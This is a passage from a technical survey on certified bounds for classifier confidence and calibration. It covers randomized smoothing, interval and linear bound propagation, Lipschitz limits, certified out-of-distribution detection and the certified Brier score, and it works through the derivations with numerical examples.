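Solving for $\bar{h}(x')$ gives the lower and upper mean-based bounds. Kumar and colleagues give this derivation as an alternative proof for $\sigma = 1$.

Salman and colleagues prove the lemma by bounding the slope of the averaged score. Among all base scores with average $p$ at $x$, the one that gives the steepest slope in a chosen direction is again 1 on one side of a half-space boundary and 0 on the other. The averaged score then has slope $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$ at $x$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the averaged score multiplies this slope by $1/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, which leaves $1/\sigma$.

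The slope limit depends strongly on the score. Over a short move, an averaged score of 0.5 can change at a rate of at most 0.40 per $\sigma$, compared with 0.18 at a score of 0.9 and 0.03 at 0.99. Salman and colleagues also prove a cruder lemma that allows 0.80 per $\sigma$ at every score. After a move of length $\sigma$, a score of 0.90 could fall to 0.10 under the cruder lemma, but only to 0.61 under the sharper one.

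*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to limit how fast their outputs can change, treats smoothing as a related method that imposes the same kind of limit by averaging instead of by architecture. The size of this limit depends only on the noise level.

### Using every sampled score

The distribution-based bound uses more information from the sampled scores than their mean. For example, if all 100,000 scores lie between 0.88 and 0.92, the extreme classifier of the mean-based bound is impossible because it outputs only zeros and ones.

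Choose thresholds $s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_n$ between 0 and 1, and let $p_j$ be the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ scores at least $s_j$. Each copy either reaches $s_j$ or does not, like a yes-or-no vote, so when $x$ moves by a distance of at most $R$, this probability stays between $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) - R/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) + R/\sigma)$. Kumar and colleagues prove this with a second version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, whose proof is the one above with the score $h$ replaced by an indicator that is 1 when $h \ge s_j$ and 0 otherwise.

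It remains to turn limits on these probabilities into limits on the average. For the lower limit, round every score down to the nearest threshold, and to 0 if it is below $s_1$. A score that reaches $s_1$ contributes $s_1$, one that also reaches $s_2$ contributes another $s_2 - s_1$, and so on. With $\underline{p}_j$ for a lower limit on $p_j$, this gives

$$\bar{h}(x') \;\ge\; s_1 \, \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}_1) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) + \sum_{j=2}^{n} (s_j - s_{j-1}) \, \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}_j) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

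For the upper limit, round every score up to the next threshold. Now a score below $s_1$ counts as $s_1$, and a score of $s_n$ or more counts as 1. With $\overline{p}_j$ for an upper limit on $p_j$,

$$\bar{h}(x') \;\le\; s_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} (s_{j+1} - s_j) \, \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\overline{p}_j) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) + (1 - s_n) \, \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\overline{p}_n) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

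In the worst case for the lower bound, the classifier's score drops in steps along the direction of the attack, from 1 through $s_n, s_{n-1}, \dots, s_1$ to 0. The drops occur at hyperplanes perpendicular to that direction. Because these hyperplanes are parallel, one classifier can have the worst possible loss at every threshold at once. In the worst case for the upper bound, the score rises in steps along the same direction.

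Emde and colleagues omit the leading term $s_1$ from the upper formula when they restate the bound. In the example below, their printed version would give an upper limit of 0.045 for a score whose lower limit is 0.82. This is probably a misprint, since a program that followed it would often return such impossible intervals, but implementations should use the formula from Kumar and colleagues.

### The band around the sampled distribution

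The limits $\underline{p}_j$ and $\overline{p}_j$ have to hold for all the thresholds together. Kumar and colleagues get them from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality of 1956. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the share of sampled scores at or above $s$ is within

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

of the true share, for every $s$ at the same time. With 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, this is 0.0062. Since the inequality covers every possible threshold, one can choose the thresholds after seeing the scores and use as many as one likes, without dividing $\alpha$ among them.

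If all 100,000 sampled scores in the earlier example with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $R = 0.25$ lie between 0.88 and 0.92, with the largest just below 0.92, then every score reaches a threshold of 0.88 and none reaches a threshold of 0.92.

For the lower limit, the true share of copies scoring 0.88 or more is at least 99.38%. The inverse normal value of 0.9938 is 2.503, so after the move the share is at least $\Phi(1.503) = 0.934$. The second threshold does not raise the lower limit, which is $0.88 \times 0.934 = 0.82$.

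The true share of copies scoring 0.92 or more is at most 0.62% before the move and at most $\Phi(-1.503) = 0.066$ after it. The upper limit is therefore $0.88 + 0.04 + 0.08 \times 0.066 = 0.925$. The resulting interval is about 0.82 to 0.93, compared with the mean-based interval of 0.60 to 0.99.

The same calculation at other distances gives the following intervals, again for a sample mean of 0.90:

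| Perturbation radius R | Mean-based interval | Distribution-based interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.77 to 0.97 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 to 0.99 | 0.82 to 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 0.23 to 1.00 | 0.61 to 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.06 to 0.99 |

With finely spaced thresholds and no sampling error, the distribution-based interval is never wider than the interval based on the average score. The function $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma)$ is convex in $p$, so its average over the thresholds is at least its value at the average $p$. The two lower limits coincide only when the share of copies above a threshold is the same for every threshold, which happens when all the scores are 0 or 1. The distribution-based bound therefore helps most when the base classifier gives steady, moderate scores, and helps little when it is nearly certain on every noisy copy.

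### Why a flat score does not give an infinite radius

Kumar and colleagues motivate the distribution-based bound with a "flat" classifier, which returns a score of 0.55 at every point of the Gaussian cloud. Its averaged score stays at 0.55 however far the input moves, so its certified radius is infinite. The mean-based bound also allows for a classifier that scores 1 on one half-space and 0 on the other. It therefore guarantees a score above 0.5 only within a distance of about 0.03 at $\sigma = 0.25$, even with no sampling error.

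In practice one sees 100,000 copies and never the entire cloud. If all of them score exactly 0.55, the DKW inequality still leaves room for 0.62% of the cloud to score 0. In the worst case this unseen region lies in the direction of the attack, and the further the cloud moves, the more of it falls inside. The lower limit is

$$0.55 \times \Phi\!\left(2.503 - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

It reaches 0.5 at $R = 0.29$, a finite radius about ten times the mean-based one, and tends to 0 as $R$ grows.

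A tighter inequality would extend this radius, but the radius would remain finite because no finite sample can exclude a small enough region with a different score. The DKW margin has the same width at every threshold, so it is wider than necessary when nearly all the copies are on one side of the threshold. For a single threshold fixed before sampling, the Clopper–Pearson method would give a lower bound of 0.99993 on the share of copies scoring at least 0.55, the same bound as for a unanimous vote, and the certified radius would rise to about 0.62.

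The number of copies affects this bound more than the mean-based one. With 1,000 copies instead of 100,000, the DKW margin is 0.062, and the lower limit at $R = 0.25$ in the example above falls from 0.82 to 0.62. The mean-based lower limit falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

### From a threshold to a radius

So far the radius was given and the score limits followed. A user may want the reverse: the largest distance within which the score provably stays above some threshold $c$. For the mean-based bound, the answer is a formula:

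$$R = \sigma \left( \Phi^{-1}(\underline{e}) - \Phi^{-1}(c) \right)$$

At $c = 0.5$ the second term is zero and the formula becomes the usual one for labels. A score above 0.5 also determines the predicted label, because softmax scores add up to 1, so no other label can score higher.

The distribution-based bound is a sum of many terms and has no such formula. But its lower limit falls steadily as $R$ grows, so Kumar and colleagues find the radius by binary search, repeatedly halving an interval and keeping the half that contains the crossing point. Starting from an interval of length 1, ten halvings locate the radius to within 0.001. The search reuses the same sampled scores, so it doesn't require running the network again.

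In the example with scores between 0.88 and 0.92, the mean-based bound certifies that the score stays above 0.8 up to a distance of 0.10, and the distribution-based bound certifies this up to 0.29.

### The margin

With many labels, a threshold of 0.5 is more than a classifier needs. If a label has a score of 0.4 and none of the other 999 exceeds 0.01, the prediction is clear, but a bound on the label's own score cannot certify it at a threshold of 0.5. Kumar and colleagues therefore study a second measure, the margin, which is the lead of label $i$ over its strongest rival:

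$$m_i(x) = h_i(x) - \max_{j \ne i} h_j(x)$$

They average it over the noisy copies to get $\bar{m}_i(x)$. On each copy, the lead over the strongest rival is at most the lead over any particular rival $j$, so after averaging

$$\bar{h}_i(x) - \bar{h}_j(x) \ge \bar{m}_i(x) \quad \text{for every } j \ne i$$

If the averaged margin is positive, label $i$ has the highest averaged score and is the prediction. A positive lower bound on the margin is therefore also a label certificate for the classifier that predicts from averaged scores.

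The margin lies between −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, and both bounds allow for this. For any score between $a$ and $b$, the mean-based bound first rescales the estimated average to $p = (\underline{e} - a)/(b - a)$, applies the usual shift, and scales back. For the margin, the lower limit is

$$\bar{m}_i(x') \ge 2 \, \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\underline{e} + 1}{2}\right) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

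If the averaged margin is 0.39, as in the example with a thousand labels, and there is no sampling error, the lower bound on the margin stays positive up to a distance of 0.13 at $\sigma = 0.25$. With only two labels, the margin is twice the score minus 1, so the score and the margin give the same radius.

The averaged margin can understate the predicted label's lead when the highest-scoring other label differs from copy to copy. Suppose one label always scores 0.4, and the remaining 0.6 goes to a second label on half the copies and to a third label on the other half. The averaged scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the first label is the prediction, but its averaged margin is −0.2 and cannot certify it.

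### One label's score and the classifier's confidence

Both bounds on $\bar{h}$ apply to the score of one fixed label, whereas confidence is the score of whichever label the classifier predicts at the perturbed input. The two are equal as long as the fixed label remains the prediction, which is guaranteed when its lower bound is above 0.5. Otherwise, another label might have a higher score.

The mean-based bound still holds here. By the lemma of Salman and colleagues, $\Phi^{-1}$ of every label's averaged score changes by at most $R/\sigma$, and so does the largest of these values. One can therefore put the confidence itself into the formula.

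The distribution-based upper limit does not carry over in the same way, because it bounds the averaged score of a single label, whereas Emde and colleagues define confidence as the largest averaged score. Take a classifier with two labels at $\sigma = 0.25$ that gives the first label a score of 0.6 on 95% of the noisy copies and 0 on the remaining 5%. The vote share is 0.95, so the label certificate reaches a distance of 0.41, and the averaged score is 0.57. If all the zeros lie on the side the attacker moves towards, they make up 48% of the copies at a distance of 0.40. The first label still wins the vote, but its averaged score drops to 0.31 and the second label's rises to 0.69. The distribution-based upper limit for the first label is 0.60, sampling error aside, which is correct for that label but lower than the largest averaged score.

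An ordinary network may rarely behave like this, but a certificate has to cover the case. Since the scores add up to 1, no other label's score can exceed 1 minus the first label's lower limit. The larger of this number and the first label's own upper limit is a valid upper limit on confidence, which is 0.69 here.

### What the experiments found

Kumar and colleagues tested the lower bounds on Cohen and colleagues' networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They certified each network at the noise level it was trained with, using 100,000 noisy copies per image and $\alpha = 0.001$. They took the thresholds from regular positions in the sorted list of sampled scores, so that equally many scores fell between neighbouring thresholds. They preferred this to evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, which would leave some intervals almost empty and others crowded.

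For each cutoff on the score or the margin, they plotted certified accuracy against radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and whose score or margin provably stays above the cutoff within that radius. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the distribution-based bound certified clearly more images than the mean-based bound on both datasets, for example at a radius of 0.25. They repeated the test at $\sigma = 0.50$. The margin with a cutoff of zero gave slightly higher certified accuracy than the averaged score.

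The looseness of Hoeffding's inequality does not fully explain why the mean-based bound did worse. Kumar and colleagues dropped the sampling margin on several of the CIFAR-10 networks and used the sample mean as if it were the true average. No valid statistical method could be expected to do better than this idealised version, but it still stayed below the distribution-based bound in most cases. The exceptions are not surprising, since the distribution-based bound is lowered by its own sampling margin and by rounding scores to thresholds, and neither affects the idealised version.

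These experiments cover only the lower limits, although the theorems give both. Bounding calibration also requires the upper limits, because a wrong prediction does the most harm when its confidence rises. Emde and colleagues therefore compared the widths of the full intervals on 500 random CIFAR-10 test images, again with the networks of Cohen and colleagues, at several noise levels and radii. The distribution-based interval was narrower throughout, so they used it in their later training experiments.

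They also found tighter certificates for networks smoothed with more noise. The reason is that the formulas depend on the distance only through $R/\sigma$. For an averaged score of 0.90, 100,000 copies and $R = 0.25$, the mean-based interval is 0.60 to 0.99 at $\sigma = 0.25$, 0.77 to 0.97 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.84 to 0.94 at $\sigma = 1$. But this comparison holds the score fixed, and more noise usually lowers both the score and the accuracy.

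### Tight for what is known

Kumar and colleagues call their bounds tight. For the mean-based bound, this means that no formula using only the average and $\sigma$ can give a narrower interval at a given distance. This is because, for any average and any distance, there is a half-space classifier that reaches both limits. Moving the input that distance in one direction lowers its averaged score to the lower limit, and moving it the opposite way raises the score to the upper limit. The distribution-based bound is tight in the same sense for a given set of thresholds and shares.

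As with the label radius, a narrower interval requires another property of the base classifier, and the interval is certified only if that property has been proven.

Delattre and colleagues tighten the bound by using a limit $L$ on how much the base classifier's score can change per unit of distance. The worst case is then a ramp instead of a jump. The ramp rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of $1/L$, and the slope of the averaged score is $L$ times the share of noisy copies that land on it. In one of their illustrations, $L = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.12$, so the ramp is 0.25 wide, about two standard deviations of the noise. At an averaged score of 0.5, this lowers the steepest possible slope from 3.3 to 2.8 per unit of distance. The gain shrinks when $\sigma$ is large compared with the ramp, because averaging over the noise then gives nearly the same result for a ramp as for a jump. It also shrinks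 when the averaged score is already high.

$L$ is hard to find. Multiplying the steepness limits of the individual layers gives a valid value, but for an ordinary ResNet-110 trained at $\sigma = 0.25$ this product is about $3 \times 10^{12}$, and a ramp that steep is practically a jump. Delattre and colleagues estimated the steepness near each image with a gradient search, which gave about 25. A search may miss the steepest point, so it gives a lower bound on the true value, but a certificate needs an upper bound. They state that the certified accuracy they compute from such estimates is an approximation, not an exact guarantee.

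The two numbers nearly agree on LiResNet, a network designed to change slowly. When it is trained at a noise level of 0.5, the product is 6 and the estimate is 4.8. The product could support a real certificate, but the benefit would be modest. At $\sigma = 0.12$ and an averaged score of 0.5, a steepness of 6 lowers the slope limit only from 3.3 to 3.1.

Extra processing of the noisy copies can also invalidate the bounds. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual formula can fail if copies on which the base classifier is unsure are discarded and only the rest are averaged. If a filter discards 90% of the copies and a label wins 90% of those that remain, its reported share is 0.9, but only 9% of all the copies were both kept and given that label. The half-space argument limits how fast the 9% can change as the input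 moves, but it does not limit the 0.9, because the fraction of copies that the filter keeps also changes.

The smallest counterexample from Khilji and colleagues has a single input number, noise with $\sigma = 1$, and a filter that keeps only noisy copies with a score above 0.9. At the input −0.1, the leading label has 57.6% of the surviving copies, so the ordinary formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Using the shares of all the copies instead gives a radius of exactly 0.1. They also found verified label changes inside such radii for AuditVotes, a published method with a confidence filter. An average of surviving scores is the same kind of ratio as a share of surviving copies, so the bounds on the averaged score do not apply to it either.

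Knowledge about the filter can recover some of the certified distance lost by the safe calculation, which uses all the copies. If the set of points that the filter keeps is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the ordinary formula remains valid for the surviving copies. For other sets, Khilji and colleagues use a proven limit on how widely the surviving copies spread. In an example where the filter keeps two narrow parallel bands, the label changes at a distance of 0.1. The safe calculation certifies 0.041, the spread-based calculation certifies 0.095, and the ordinary formula, which is invalid here, gives 0.119. On a learned image classifier with a filter chosen in advance, the spread-based calculation certified more images than the safe one, without any further runs of the network.

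## Confidence bounds that need no random sampling

With access to a network's weights, one can propagate the whole perturbation ball through its layers to get a range for each logit. These ranges bound the network's confidence, and the bounds have no failure probability because the calculation involves no random sampling. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, uses only the network's scores, so it has to sample noisy copies of the input, and it certifies the averaged classifier instead of the network itself.

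### Intervals through a tiny network

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and three logits:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$

$$z_1 = 2.5h_1 + 2.5h_2 + 1, \quad z_2 = 2.5h_1 - 2.5h_2 - 2, \quad z_3 = -2.5h_1 + 2.5h_2 + 2$$

The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ is the ReLU, a common nonlinear step in neural networks. For the input (0.6, 0.4), the logits are 4, 0 and 0, and the confidence is 0.965. Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate of the input by up to 0.1, which is a limit in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

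| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| $h_1$ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0.4 |
| $z_1$ | 3 | 5 |
| $z_2$ | −1 | 1 |
| $z_3$ | −1 | 1 |

The upper limit of $h_2$ combines the highest $x_1$ with the lowest $x_2$, since $x_2$ has a negative weight. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so one can apply it to each limit separately.

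For a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, it is quicker to track the midpoint $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of each interval:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r$$

Here $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues put the total computation at about two ordinary runs of the network in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018).

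### From logits to confidence

A label's softmax score is lowest when its own logit is at the lower limit and all the others are at their upper limits. With $l_j$ and $u_j$ for the limits of logit $j$, the score of label 1 satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne 1} e^{u_j - l_1}} \;\le\; p_1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne 1} e^{l_j - u_1}}$$

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from these limits. In the example, the lower limit is $1/(1 + 2e^{-2}) \approx 0.79$ and the upper limit is $1/(1 + 2e^{-6}) \approx 0.995$. The first logit is always larger than the other two, so the label cannot change and the first class's softmax score is the confidence.

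The interval is valid but too wide. Inside the box both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so the first logit simplifies to $5x_1 + 1$ and lies between 3.5 and 4.5. Interval propagation combined the lowest $h_1$ with the lowest $h_2$, but these occur at different values of $x_2$, 0.3 and 0.5. The true range of the confidence is 0.936 to 0.978.

Gowal and colleagues remove some of this looseness by bounding the differences between logits directly from the last hidden layer. The difference $z_1 - z_2$ equals $5h_2 + 3$, which lies between 3 and 5, whereas subtracting the two logit intervals gives a range of 2 to 6. The same method bounds $z_1 - z_3$ between 3 and 5, and together these bounds narrow the confidence interval to $[0.91, 0.987]$.

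This trick removes the slack of only one layer. Slack builds up from layer to layer in a deep network, so the limits for an ordinarily trained network are often too loose to be useful. Gowal and colleagues therefore put the interval limits into the training loss and slowly raised the perturbation size from zero, which trained the network to have tight intervals. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, they proved the label correct for 32% of test images. On ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, they proved it for 6% at 1/255. These are label certificates, but confidence limits for the same networks would start from the same intervals.

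### Lines instead of boxes

Interval propagation discards information about how neurons depend on each other. Linear relaxation keeps some of it by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input $y$ lies between −1 and 3, its output is at least $y$ and at most $0.75(y + 1)$. Substituting such lines backwards through the layers bounds each logit above and below by linear functions of the input, whose extreme values over a ball have a simple formula. In the tiny network, this gives the exact range of 3.5 to 4.5 for the first logit.

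*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version called CROWN. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the two lines that bound each neuron the same slope. CROWN chooses the lower line to fit each neuron, which raised the average certified radius by 19% to 26% on large networks. The radii were still small, averaging 0.0017 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm (less than half a step on the 0 to 255 pixel scale) and 0.075 in Euclidean distance for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. Two later versions, α-CROWN and β-CROWN, tune the slopes by gradient descent and split undecided neurons into on and off cases. They give tighter bounds but take more computation.

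Wei and colleagues instead tighten the last step, the softmax, by enclosing it between curved surfaces that fit more closely than the flat ones used before. They use these surfaces to bound the worst Brier score, summed over all labels, of an ensemble of five networks whose scores are averaged. On 100 MNIST images (handwritten digits), the Brier score was 0.048 without an attack and provably at most 0.131 for changes of up to 2/256. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.690, with a proven limit of 0.917. An ensemble that gave each of the ten labels a score of 0.1 would get 0.90, so the CIFAR-10 limit does not rule out an attack that makes the ensemble do worse than that.

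### Networks with a proven limit on slope

A Lipschitz constant gives confidence limits without following any intervals. Suppose the vector of logits is $L$-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance. The gap between two logits then changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L R$ within distance $R$. The odds of label 1 are

$$\frac{p_1}{1 - p_1} = \frac{1}{\sum_{j \ne 1} e^{-(z_1 - z_j)}}$$

and if no gap changes by more than $\sqrt{2}\,LR$, the odds change by at most a factor of $e^{\sqrt{2}LR}$. So for every $x'$ within distance $R$ of $x$,

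$$\left| \log\frac{p_1(x')}{1 - p_1(x')} - \log\frac{p_1(x)}{1 - p_1(x)} \right| \le \sqrt{2}\, L R$$

As with the mean-based bound, the limit is the same for every label and therefore also holds for the confidence.

With $L = 1$ and a confidence of 0.9, an attacker who can move the input by 0.25 can push the confidence no lower than 0.86 and no higher than 0.93. With $L = 10$, the interval is 0.21 to 0.997. A small $L$ also has a drawback. With $L = 1$, the input must move at least 1.55 for the confidence to rise from 0.5 to 0.9, so the network may have to assign low confidence to images that lie close together.

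The constant also has to be proven, and the proven value for the ordinary ResNet-110 in the previous section was far too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues discuss a less computationally demanding alternative, the CLEVER score, which uses extreme value theory to estimate the local slope from samples. The score scales to large networks and reflects their relative robustness, but they note that it is not a certified bound.

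### Upper limits for unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on ten kinds of object should have low confidence on an image that shows none of them, but networks often assign such images high confidence. Even a network trained to have low confidence on these images can become confident after a small perturbation. Certifying low confidence requires only an upper bound on the confidence, but the bound must hold for every label.

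Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, train networks to have low certified bounds on confidence for unfamiliar images. They compute interval upper bounds on all differences between logits and take the largest, $a$. If $a$ is zero, all logits are equal throughout the ball and each of the $K$ labels has a score of $1/K$. The training loss adds $\log(a^2/2 + 1)$ on unfamiliar images to the usual loss on familiar ones. The unfamiliar images came from a set of 50 million photographs, a few of which showed CIFAR-10 objects. Forcing low confidence on those few also lowered confidence on familiar images, so for CIFAR-10 the best compromise applied the worst-case penalty only to the easiest 80% of each batch. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the trained CIFAR-10 network's confidence provably stays below 22.7% when no pixel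 value changes by more than 0.01.

The usual summary is the AUC, the chance that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. The guaranteed AUC replaces each unfamiliar image's confidence with its proven upper limit, and the attacked AUC replaces it with the highest confidence an attack found. The true worst-case AUC lies between the two.

| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Largest change | Accuracy | Guaranteed AUC | Attacked AUC |
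|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 96.3% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 42.3% | 48.2% |
| Meinke and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.01 | 95.0% | 53.3% | 54.1% |
| Meinke and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.01 | 77.2% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| Meinke and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet (animals) | Flowers | 0.01 | 97.3% | 57.5% | 58.0% |
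| Berrada and colleagues | MNIST | EMNIST (letters) | 0.01 | not listed | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| Berrada and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | not listed | 29.5% | 67.4% |

The SVHN guarantee is close to perfect, and the method did not reduce accuracy there. On CIFAR-10 the guarantee is worse than chance, though an ordinary network reached only 13.0% under attack and had no guarantee. The method also needs networks shallow enough to keep the intervals tight, and when its developers later tried it on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

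Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this by certifying only a small second network. This discriminator estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image is familiar. The final score of label $y$ mixes the classifier's own score $s_y$ with a uniform guess:

$$p_y(x) = q(x)\, s_y(x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

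The classifier's score is at most 1, so the confidence anywhere in the ball is at most $\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\overline{q}$, where $\overline{q}$ is the proven upper limit on the discriminator. If $\overline{q} = 0.1$ and there are ten labels, no attack within the ball can raise the confidence above 0.19. The bound holds for any classifier network. Meinke and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 with a five-layer discriminator and matched the accuracy of ordinary training. They also constrained the discriminator's last layer so that the confidence provably falls towards $1/K$ as an input moves infinitely far from the data, where ordinary ReLU networks become more confident.

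The attacked and guaranteed AUCs are nearly equal, so the interval limits are nearly exact for these discriminators. But a deployed detector needs a cutoff, and an AUC does not give one. Meinke and colleagues found that, with a cutoff that accepts 95% of familiar images, neither their method nor any other could prove a useful limit on how many attacked unfamiliar images the detector accepts. The formula also gives no useful lower limit on the confidence for familiar images, so it cannot bound the calibration error on those images.

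Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, bound the predictions of networks that are themselves random. Dropout networks switch neurons off at random, and Bayesian networks draw their weights from a distribution. Such a network's prediction is its average softmax output, much like the averaged score in smoothing, except that the randomness is inside the network. Berrada and colleagues bound the exact average without sampling. They drop the requirement that each layer's input match the previous layer's output and add a penalty for each mismatch. Any choice of penalties gives a valid upper limit. A gradient search looks for penalties that make the limit tight, and a poor search only makes it looser. The final step takes time proportional to $3^K$ for $K$ labels. This factor is 59,049 for ten labels, but it makes the method infeasible for a hundred.

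They did not train their networks to be easy to certify. For the CIFAR-10 dropout network in the table, plain bound propagation guaranteed an AUC of 0%, and their method raised this to 29.5%. That is still far below the AUC of 67.4% under attack, even though the input changes are only a quarter of one pixel step. The guarantee also requires bounded randomness, so they cut off the Bayesian weights at three standard deviations.

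Later work on unfamiliar inputs offers other kinds of assurance. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) proves that a test based on the distance to the nearest training example detects adversarial inputs if the perturbation is large enough, but this does not bound the classifier's confidence. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives a lower bound on confidence for familiar inputs from adversarial training, but the argument assumes a bounded training loss and does not certify individual inputs. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) reports that such perturbation-based detectors resist attacks in one direction but remain vulnerable in the other. Its own detector takes a median over noisy copies, and the evidence for its robustness comes from testing it against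 attacks.

### Compared with smoothing

Certifying the network directly gives a guarantee for the network in use, with no failure probability and no correction for certifying 10,000 images at once. Interval bounds also take far less computation than running the network on 100,000 noisy copies of an image.

Bounds that need no random sampling are limited to smaller networks and radii. Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify a ResNet-50 on full-size ImageNet photographs, while the 6% from interval training was for shrunken images. Smoothing also needs special training, but it works with any architecture.

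The radii are hard to compare because they are measured in different norms. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.01 to all 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of 0.55. A smoothing certificate with that radius covers the whole $\ell_\infty$ box of radius 0.01, but at $\sigma = 0.25$ it requires a vote share of about 0.987. An $\ell_\infty$ certificate of radius 0.01 covers all changes of Euclidean length up to 0.01, but not all longer ones, because an attacker could put a longer change into a single pixel value.

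In principle, calibration can be certified using confidence bounds computed with or without random sampling. Emde and colleagues assume only that each prediction's label stays fixed under perturbation and that its confidence stays within a known interval, and they state both assumptions for a general norm. They describe smoothing as state of the art for Euclidean certificates on large models and datasets.

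## The worst-case Brier score

An interval for one input does not limit the error across a whole dataset. A lender may know how far an attacker can move the model's confidence for each applicant and still not know how badly calibrated its risk estimates could become overall. Emde and colleagues add that companies monitor the calibration of safety-critical systems and may withdraw a model when its calibration worsens, so an attacker could put a system out of service by shifting its confidences without changing any predicted labels. To bound this damage, they compute the largest top-label Brier score that an attacker could cause on a dataset, which they call the certified Brier score (CBS).

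### Two premises

The user first chooses a perturbation radius $R$, the size of attack that the system should withstand. The method then needs two certificates for every input $x_i$, covering all perturbations $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le R$:

1. The predicted label at $x_i + \delta$ is the same as at $x_i$.
2. The confidence at $x_i + \delta$ lies between a known lower limit $l_i$ and a known upper limit $u_i$.

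With randomized smoothing, the vote share gives the first certificate and the bounds on the averaged score give the second.

The first premise fails for inputs whose certified radius is smaller than $R$. Emde and colleagues leave these inputs out, so the certified Brier score at $R$ is an average over the rest. *Certified Calibration* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop version of the paper, explains that these inputs are excluded because a classifier that abstains has no well-defined confidence to score, whereas certified accuracy counts an abstention as an error.

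### The formula

The top-label Brier score is the average of the squared gaps $(c_i - z_i)^2$, where $z_i$ is the confidence of prediction $i$ and $c_i$ is its correctness (1 or 0). Each gap depends on only one confidence, and the attacker perturbs each input separately, so the average is largest when every gap is as large as the interval for its confidence allows.

For a correct prediction the squared gap is $(1 - z_i)^2$, which grows as the confidence falls, so the worst case is the lower limit. For a wrong prediction it is $z_i^2$, which grows with the confidence, so the worst case is the upper limit. For $n$ predictions this gives

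$$\text{CBS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Bigl[ c_i \, (1 - l_i)^2 + (1 - c_i) \, u_i^2 \Bigr]$$

Emde and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose another choice of confidences gave a higher score. It would have to differ from this one in at least one prediction. If that prediction is correct, its confidence must be above $l_i$, and if it is wrong, its confidence must be below $u_i$. Either change shrinks the gap between confidence and correctness, which lowers the score and contradicts the assumption.

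Take two predictions. The first is correct, and its confidence can lie anywhere between 0.60 and 0.70. The second is wrong, and its confidence can lie anywhere between 0.60 and 0.65. The worst case puts the first at 0.60 and the second at 0.65:

$$\text{CBS} = \frac{(1 - 0.60)^2 + 0.65^2}{2} = \frac{0.16 + 0.4225}{2} = 0.291$$

The most favourable confidences, 0.70 and 0.60, give 0.225, so the attacker can move the Brier score only between 0.225 and 0.291. The worst-case ECE of the two predictions is harder to find because it also depends on whether they fall in the same bin.

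The calculation takes one pass through the data and involves no search. Emde and colleagues call their Brier bounds analytic and their ECE bounds approximate. If both premises hold for every input, the certified Brier score is a true upper limit.

### Why the labels must not flip

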